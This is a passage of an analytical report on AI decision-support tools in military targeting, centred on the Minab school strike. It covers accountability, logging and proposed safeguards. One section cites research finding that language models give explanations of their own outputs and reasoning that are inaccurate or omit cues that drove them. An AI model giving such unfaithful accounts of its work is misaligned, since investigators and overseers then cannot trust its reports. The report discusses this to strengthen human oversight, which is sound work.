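The number of deaths per strike also leaves out any effect Maven had on the number of strikes. Maven's purposes included finding more targets and speeding up attacks. If it caused some of the extra strikes, the deaths in those strikes are part of its effect, even if each strike was as careful as before. The rate per strike is what a commander needs when choosing between two ways of hitting one depot, but a government deciding whether to adopt the platform also needs to know how many more strikes will follow.

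### What would show that AI makes strikes more precise

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" and leaves the US military better prepared to win in a "responsible, precise" way. Israel's military makes a similar claim for its tools. Neither Palantir nor the Israeli military has published figures that would let an outsider test these claims, and the figures critics cite can't isolate the software's effect.

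Manson reports that Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. The models may have done better in Somalia, because developers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. These figures are far too old to be evidence against today's tools.

To determine how a tool affects civilian harm, a military would need to record, for every strike, which tools staff used and at which step, who identified the target, what rules applied, how long people spent checking the target and how many civilians were nearby. Without relying on the original target folder, investigators would then have to establish whom each strike harmed. Researchers could compare similar strikes made with and without a given tool under the same rules. They would also need records of the proposed targets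 that staff rejected, since a tool may protect people by keeping a bad target off the list.

The comparison would need about 680 strikes with the tool and 680 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one harmful strike in seven and one in five, at the usual 5% significance level. US forces have carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia so far in 2026, a record, and at that pace collecting the data would take about twelve years. The Iran war had enough strikes, but *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 there, which leaves hardly any strikes without it to compare.

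A military command could compare Maven-assisted target identification with an independent check before any strike. It could take a random sample of proposed targets, have a second team check each one using new imagery and outside sources without seeing Maven's output, and count the civilian sites each method missed. This would measure identification errors, which cause much of the harm, without putting anyone at extra risk.

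The available data is getting worse. According to DeCamp, Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and protecting civilians. Congress already requires the annual report that acknowledged the deaths in Yemen, and could require it to state whether AI helped select the target in each case.

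## Who answers for a mistaken strike

Even if the Pentagon disclosed that AI had helped select the school in Minab, that would not settle who must answer for the strike. People who call for accountability may want an explanation, discipline within the military, a criminal conviction, or an investigation and amends by the state. Each requires different proof, so a government can owe the families an explanation or compensation even if no court could convict anyone.

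### Four kinds of accountability

| Kind | Who owes it | What someone has to show | What a language model affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | Anyone who proposed, checked or approved the target | Nothing about fault | Whether the reasons rest on a summary that nobody saved |
| Discipline | Members of the armed forces | A duty, awareness of it, and a failure to perform it | Whether the person could have checked the output |
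| Criminal liability for a war crime | Individuals | A serious violation and a guilty state of mind | What the person knew when approving the target |
| Investigation and repair | The state | A credible allegation for an investigation, a violation by its forces for compensation | Very little |

Software affects the state's responsibility the least. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, to which the United States is a party, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. Nobody has to identify the guilty officer first, and a faulty tool is no defence. Governments also pay without admitting a violation. The United States did so in 1996, agreeing to pay $61.8 million over the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down. According to Torpey, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for Minab by September.

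Officials could give the reasons for a mistaken strike first, because they can explain what staff believed about a building without deciding whether anyone committed a crime. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law can't give the public the legal clarity it wants right after an attack that kills civilians. Stewart and Ali report that the senators who wrote to the Pentagon in July wanted an unclassified account of the reasons and a plan to prevent a repeat. Admiral Cooper had told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base, but that doesn't explain why planners missed the wall between the school and the base.

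The Pentagon's own inquiry is administrative. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* explains that such an inquiry can recommend discipline and condolence payments but must refer any sign of a crime to criminal investigators. The article's questions for the investigating officer include what the intended target was and why any error in identifying it occurred, but none mentions software. For a strike planned on Maven, the officer also needs to ask which tools each person used and what that person believed the tools had checked.

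### Dereliction or recklessness at Minab

In March, Just Security's analysis of the strike, *When Intelligence Fails*, concluded that the failure to verify the target broke the law of war but was probably not a war crime. The Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, generally requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. Commanders can also be liable for crimes by their subordinates. The analysis read the statute as requiring that commanders knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and concluded that they were unlikely to be liable without evidence that someone had specifically warned them. That reading is too strict, because the statute sets this test only for other superiors, such as civilian officials, and military commanders can be liable if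 they should have known of the crimes.

According to the analysis, dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law, was a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty to verify the target, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to perform it, either deliberately or through negligence. The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone meant to hit a school.

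In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness", as quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). The mission found that US forces had aimed at the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

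Much of the disagreement is about what state of mind the law requires. Additional Protocol I uses "wilfully" for its most serious offences, and the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that this covers recklessness. The Rome Statute's general rule is stricter about what prosecutors must prove. Just Security's contributors also differ on this, and its article on investigations treats a reckless failure to take precautions as a war crime.

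The mission also needed less proof than a criminal court would. It looked for "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a crime, whereas a prosecutor has to prove what a particular person knew. The mission acknowledges that it worked without US answers to its questions or the results of the Pentagon's inquiry, in a passage quoted in *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026). Its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict, but finds this part of the mission's case weak. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, also thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

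The mission's choice of offence, an indiscriminate attack, is one difficulty, because that term usually describes attacks not directed at a specific military objective. But the mission found that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Planners seem to have aimed carefully at one building that they wrongly took to be military.

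In July, after the March analysis, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about out-of-date target data. The report weakens the case that the strike was an innocent database error, but it probably isn't enough to establish command responsibility. The warnings might show that commanders should have known their data was unreliable, but under that doctrine a commander answers only for crimes that subordinates commit, and staff who believed the building was military lacked the intent that the Rome Statute generally requires. The warnings would be much better evidence of dereliction, because an officer who bypasses a warning to save time can hardly claim not to have known that the data needed checking.

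Whether the warnings also prove recklessness depends on which risk an officer must be aware of. Suppose that each of 1,000 targets has an independent 1% chance of being a civilian site (an invented rate). Any one target is then 99% likely to be lawful, but the chance that the list contains at least one civilian site is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. An officer who approves the whole list after a warning about its data therefore knows that it almost certainly includes a civilian site, though not which one. A court might still require that the officer was aware of the risk to the school itself.

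The mission has a reasonable legal basis for treating recklessness as enough, but there is little public evidence of what any individual knew. CNN relied on anonymous sources, and nobody has published the warnings or the names of those who saw them. Dereliction is the easier charge to prove on the public evidence so far.

### Who is responsible for the data

Palantir denies responsibility for the data in Maven, and two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government remains primarily responsible for the data's quality, according to Torpey. Several government offices share that responsibility.

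The Defense Intelligence Agency maintained the record and answers for letting it go out of date. In Just Security's interpretation, the offence of dereliction covers only people in uniform, so a civilian analyst at the agency could lose their job but not face that charge. Officers at Central Command turned the record into coordinates and entered the site into Maven. They had their own duty to check the record, and they answer for any assumption that the software had checked it. A lawyer who reviews such a file answers for the advice, including any failure to ask how old the facts are. The commander answers for approving the target and for the pace everyone else had to keep.

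The people involved in a mistaken strike can each blame someone else, but that is not a defence. Additional Protocol I places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so several people can breach it at once.

Palantir's statement about the data also does not settle the company's responsibility as the maker of the software. A vendor helps decide whether the screen shows a record's age beside a recommendation, and whether training materials explain which checks the software does not make. There is no public evidence that Palantir's staff led users to expect Maven to flag stale records, but if they had, the company would share the blame for that belief.

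Palantir's position has changed since the strike, because it has added features that check for facts disqualifying a target. Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described a new focus on civilian protection in November. If Maven lets another school through as a target, the company will find it harder to argue that looking for such errors is not its job.

Victims' families would struggle to enforce any of this in an American court. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, relatives sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims because they arose from combat. In practice, the Pentagon is best placed to hold a vendor accountable, through its contracts.

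### Whether AI leaves a gap in responsibility

Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be blamed for what certain machines do. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control. The makers and users of a machine that learns cannot fully predict what it will do, so in some cases they lack that control. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if a weapon chooses its own targets, it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and it makes no sense to punish the machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

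The usual answer is that commanders remain responsible for the tools they choose. For example, a commander who fires inaccurate artillery near a village is responsible if a shell hits a house, even though nobody could have predicted where that shell would land.

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can be wrongly blamed for an outcome they had little control over, which protects the system and those who designed it. Elish compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

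Suppose an analyst has three minutes to check a model's summary of the fuel depot's folder, but a proper check takes ten. The summary leaves out the clinic, she approves it, and a bomb kills two patients.

Matthias's argument applies to this particular omission, which nobody chose or could have foreseen. But anyone who deploys a language model can foresee that it will sometimes leave things out, and can measure how often by planting reports of clinics in test folders. Someone decided to use the model without that test, and someone set the three-minute limit. Sparrow's argument applies less well, because the model wrote a summary and people made the decisions.

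The argument that commanders are responsible therefore works fairly well here. It assigns responsibility to whoever set the pace and accepted the tool without asking for its error rate. But it is hard to apply in practice, because an inquiry can more easily show that one analyst skipped a check than that a headquarters gave hundreds of analysts too little time.

Elish's warning therefore matters most for the analyst, because her name is on the approval and the log shows that she spent three minutes on it. According to Just Security, a human must remain accountable at the point of approval, but this protects civilians only if that human can stop a strike on a bad target. Under the test for dereliction, she should have a good defence if she never had time to do the check, but much of the blame is hers if she had an hour and never opened the new imagery.

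The gap in the Minab case seems different, because knowledge was split between people. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, and commanders were reportedly warned in 2026 that their data was old, but nobody who approved the strike is reported to have known both things. Criminal liability depends on what an individual knew, so criminal law handles such cases badly, with or without AI. A language model can make the problem worse by leaving out the one sentence that would have informed the commander. It can also reduce the problem by showing a specific warning to a named officer, though some officers may prefer a tool that doesn't warn them, because they couldn't later deny having seen the warning.

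### What a usable record contains

An investigator can sort out these cases only if the platform saved enough at the time. For the depot, a usable record would contain:

- the whole prompt, including any standing instructions from whoever set up the tool, because a request for "fuel activity" may explain why the clinic's web page never came up
- the documents the model received, in order and as they stood that night, along with the search results it did not receive
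- the exact version of the model and its settings, since different headquarters may run the same tool on different models
- the model's output and every later edit, because an officer may have deleted "possibly an ambulance" from a summary that included it
- the reviewer's reasons in her own words, what she opened and for how long, and any warning she dismissed

The platform has to save the model's output because the same prompt may not produce it again, as Jensen and colleagues found when they repeated their crisis questions.

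If asked why it left out the clinic, the model will produce an explanation, but this is new text written after the event and may not describe what produced the summary. For example, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Haiku estimated the approximate sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

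The reasoning that a model writes before it answers can be incomplete too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another group at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced all of these and may report their reasoning more fully. But factors that an explanation could easily omit, such as the order of the options, may still change their answers, so an explanation that discussed only the merits of an answer would sometimes leave out part of the cause.

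An investigator can treat the model's explanation as a hypothesis to test. Suppose the model left out a clinic, and its explanation was that the report of the clinic was unreliable. The investigator can run the saved prompt many times with that report marked as confirmed, and many times with it moved ahead of the other reports. If only the move makes the model include the clinic, the report's position probably mattered more than its reliability. People also give inaccurate accounts of their own reasons, especially once they know that a decision killed someone, so the reviewer should write down her reasons before the strike.

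## Rules and safeguards for decision-support tools

Good records help investigators after a strike. Rules made beforehand could improve the review itself, but most existing rules on military AI cover weapons that choose and attack targets, not software that advises a person.

### What binds an advisory tool now

The main US policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it focuses on how people select and engage targets with autonomous weapons. The directive would apply to a missile that chose which truck to hit in the fuel depot's yard, but it does not govern a model's summary that leaves out the clinic, even if an officer then orders the strike. The law of war still requires the officer to verify the target, whatever software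 she uses.

The defence authorisation act for 2026 added some oversight. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees when it waives the directive, for which weapon, why and for how long, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Section 1533 concerns assessments of military AI based on the risk of each use, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section. Section 1533 could matter more for language models, because a use can be risky without involving a weapon.

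The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy memo calls for faster adoption to achieve "Military AI Dominance". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The directive containing that requirement still seems to be in force. In June, ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cited its call for human judgment, and lawmakers were drafting changes to it. The letter also argues that federal law does not clearly require real human control even when a weapon selects and kills a person.

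### What the companies allow

On 27 February 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI soon signed a deal that allows "any lawful use", a term Human Rights Watch describes as a new government requirement. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September. Google had dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons from its published principles a year before Hegseth's order.

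The dispute had little to do with advisory tools. Anthropic's limits allowed Claude to summarise intelligence and help identify points of interest in Iran, and "any lawful use" allows the same work. The war also did not depend on one vendor. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn declaration from June in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows. Those workflows helped US forces deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Company terms are a poor substitute for law because a customer can escape them by changing suppliers.

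### What Congress has proposed

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), held on 16 September, examined decision-support systems along with autonomous weapons. The commission is a bipartisan House body that does not write bills. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None was a serving official, so the hearing did not test the Pentagon's account of how it reviews targets.

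Senators introduced several bills in May and June, including Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require uncertain or anomalous outputs to go to a person for further review. Mark Kelly's would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. A bill by Kelly and Tom Cotton would require the Pentagon to study whether AI erodes its users' skills.

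Parts of these proposals went into the defence authorisation bills for 2027. Section 1647 of the Senate version covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would require testing in realistic conditions, a repository of failures, and training in how to question and override the software. It would also require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", which includes being able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the system's use of force. That definition suits weapons better than software that writes summaries, because an officer could have full power to stop an attack on the depot but not know she had a reason to if the summary left it out.

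The House version would cover more of the targeting cycle. Section 1524 would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The committee's draft listed operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". He said human planning has built-in checks because planners with different expertise take part. Bill Bender, a retired general, supports oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves.

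Neither version is law yet. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most of the opposition concerned the war in Iran, not the AI provisions. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House's bill with a Senate committee draft (2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress usually reaches a compromise in December or January.

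Just Security notes that the proposals do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs, and do not address the pace of operations. These gaps would remain even if every provision survived. The clearest benchmark is in Elissa Slotkin's bill, which would allow a waiver for an autonomous weapon only if its error rate were no higher than a trained operator's. The Senate's defence bill drops the waiver, and nobody has proposed a similar test for a tool that summarises target folders.

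### The Red Cross and other states

International talks also focus on weapons. States meeting in Geneva in September discussed a draft text on autonomous weapons that combines prohibitions with regulations. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the draft's attention to the role of humans. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

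The UN held broader informal, non-binding exchanges on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, according to Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military* (2026). States want different things from advisory tools. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues collected official and military statements in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024). Japan wanted AI to speed up decisions by 2027, while an Australian defence paper described high-level strategy as beyond current AI. A Russian text expressed hope of "completely eliminating the influence of the human factor", the opposite of what the Geneva draft emphasises.

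### Answering before the tool does

A command can make review more reliable without waiting for Congress. Armed forces have published little evidence on specific safeguards, so most of the experiments below come from medicine, airport security and other civilian work.

One safeguard is to hide the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. For the depot, she would review last week's imagery and the source reports, write "separate building, probably a clinic", and only then see the model's answer, "warehouse". The disagreement would be on record, and she would have to explain any change of mind.

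In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that made people think before accepting advice, including one that asked for their own answer first, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants rated the most helpful designs worst, so a military command that chose software based on user satisfaction might reject them.

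Besides recording an answer first, the reviewer needs the evidence in front of her both when she answers and when she sees the model's answer. The participants who reversed their judgments when a robot disagreed had also answered first, but they could not look at the picture again. The reviewer must then do the reading the model was supposed to save her, so a command could limit this check to the few questions that matter most, such as what the building is now and who uses it.

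### A second reviewer with different sources

In the earlier example, one reviewer working from the same folders as the model let through an average of 6.8 of ten wrong targets, and adding a second reviewer with those folders helped little. Suppose the second reviewer never sees the folders and works from new imagery and local websites. If she catches 60% of all errors, whatever their cause, 6.8 × 0.4 = 2.7 get through. She catches a smaller share of the model's mistakes than her colleague, but she helps more because she can find errors that the folders don't reveal.

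Medicine offers only partial support. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, but both look at the same images, so the second reader can catch the first's mistake but not a mislabelled scan. Double reading also takes twice the staff. In targeting, fresh imagery may be scarcer than staff, because satellites and drones cannot look for new targets while photographing old ones.

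### Planting known errors

Airport X-ray machines can insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags, record whether the operator notices, and then reveal the test. A targeting staff could similarly add altered target folders to the review queue, such as one that labels a known school as a barracks, and count how many reviewers reject them.

Planting errors for reviewers to find would measure the share they catch, which no public account of Maven gives. It might also raise that share. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people looking for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Planted errors make mistakes less rare, and reviewers quickly learn when they were wrong, which seldom happens with real strikes.

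A reviewer who catches eight out of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so ten tests are too few to judge one person. A team that catches 80 out of 100 probably has a true rate between 71% and 87%. At two hours a file, those 100 tests would take 200 hours, or ten hours for each of twenty reviewers. Testers must also plant the kinds of error that occur in practice, including omissions, or the score will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. They also need a reliable way to remove every false folder, because a fake barracks left in the system could become a real target.

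### Dates that block approval

Software can reject an approval if nobody has observed the site within a set period, such as the 90-day limit that the 2015 collateral damage rules set for imagery. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike, so it matters whether the software blocks the approval or only warns the user.

*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom et al., 2010) describes a randomised trial of hospital software that blocked clinicians from ordering a blood thinner together with an antibiotic that makes it dangerous. About 57% of the blocked clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with about 14% of those without the block. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

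A block on the depot would likewise force someone to check the site, but it could also delay an urgent strike when the site has not changed. A named officer should therefore be able to lift the block for a stated reason. The date has to come from the image, because staff under pressure could otherwise type today's date without checking.

### Limits on workload and counts of refusals

US laboratory rules let a technician examine no more than 100 cervical smear slides by eye in 24 hours. *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies* (Sokolovskaya et al., 2015), a small pilot study, illustrates the reason for a limit. When five radiologists read scans at about twice their usual speed, their rate of major misses rose from 10% to 26.6%.

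For targets, a limit could be one file per reviewer every two hours. A reviewer on 12-hour shifts would then clear 24 files in the 96 hours mentioned in the Grok declaration. Checking all 2,000 targets in that time would take 84 reviewers, while a team of twenty would clear 480. To avoid reducing the number of strikes, the force would have to hire more people or start checking earlier. According to Just Security, the US military tends to resist limits on pace. Managers might also treat the maximum as a quota.

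Counting refusals takes little effort, but the count is easy to misread. If 1% of targets are wrong, a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of finding nothing to refuse in 100 files. After 300 files the chance falls to 5%, so a longer run of approvals deserves a closer look. A high refusal rate proves little, because a reviewer who knows her supervisor is counting may refuse a few files to look careful. The count becomes useful when read alongside her results on the planted errors, which show whether she refuses the right files.

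### Three schemes for dividing the work

These safeguards take time, so several authors have tried to decide where people must check and where software can proceed alone.

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, proposes a controller, hosted by West Point, that sets the level of human checking for each target. Its main inputs are the AI's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. At maximum human involvement, a person verifies the output of every stage. At minimum involvement, software finds the target, picks the weapon and assesses the danger to others, and a person only validates and authorises the attack.

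The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. In one example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half low and half moderate, while a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. Four rules therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose the rules assign moderate (0.5), minimum (0), maximum (1) and moderate (0.5) checking. Their weighted average is 0.5. Results below 0.25 mean minimum checking and those above 0.75 mean maximum, so this target gets moderate checking.

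Lowrance and colleagues treat an image classifier's confidence score as the probability that the classifier is right, though they acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar images. This is accurate only if the score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the detections scored at 0.9 are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that modern classifiers tend to be overconfident. If only 70% of the detections scored at 0.9 are correct, 1,000 of them contain 300 errors instead of the expected 100, and the controller gives those errors the lightest checks.

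Calibration would not solve the problem of old data, because a language model's confidence concerns only the text it received. A model could be right to report 99% confidence that the folder describes seven warehouses, even if the site now includes a clinic. The controller could take the age of the last observation as another input, but if it averaged the inputs, high confidence could outweigh an old image. Old imagery should therefore trigger a human check regardless of the other inputs. The single dial has a similar weakness, because a commander who accepts the risk of wasting a shell on a decoy may not accept the risk of hitting a clinic.

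Using a score to direct human attention can work. In a Swedish trial of more than 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used an AI's risk score to help decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. This cut the reading workload by 44%, and radiologists found slightly more cancers in the AI-supported group. But biopsies and later screening can show whether the score was right, and the trial compared the arrangement with ordinary practice, whereas the targeting controller's inventors have not yet tested their design.

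In an essay for the Modern War Institute, retired Army targeting officer Jesse Crifasi argues that AI should assist but not replace people in applying the rules of engagement, assessing proportionality and determining military necessity, with commanders making the final decision on lethal force. He relies on explanations as a safeguard and does not discuss confidence scores. He rejects methods that cannot justify their results, calling them a "legal showstopper". This approach assumes that the explanations are accurate, but a language model's account of its own output may not be.

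Crifasi's list also leaves a gap at the step that failed at Minab, establishing a target's function. He expects AI to speed up this step and thinks it could eliminate errors that people introduce during vetting. But if a school is mistaken for a barracks, the later checks he reserves for people seldom correct the error. His warning about vocabulary is more useful. In Army usage, to "destroy" a target means to stop it from functioning for the rest of the mission, so staff should test whether a model uses such words as they do.

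Probasco and colleagues, three of whom worked at CSET, ask whether a tool has a well-defined scope, whether its data supports its conclusions, and how its users understand its output, rather than assigning steps. A model that lists the dates of reports about the depot passes fairly easily. One that predicts when the enemy brigades will retreat does not, because there are few comparable cases and the enemy is hiding the relevant facts. They also want commanders to qualify operators, keep certifying units, appoint AI safety officers, and adjust or stop a tool's use when conditions change. These measures address the risk, which the other two schemes miss, that an organisation keeps the same software but quietly cuts the checking around it.

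They are also the most sceptical about stated confidence, warning that language models can assert false information confidently and invent reasons that users find persuasive. They suggest that a system should report that unrest followed in 90% of the cases with the same indicators, rather than give a 90% chance of an uprising. A reader can then ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble this one. For the northern building, the system would replace "99% likely to be a warehouse" with "In 200 checks of records this old, 12 buildings had changed use", which gives an officer a reason to ask for a new picture.
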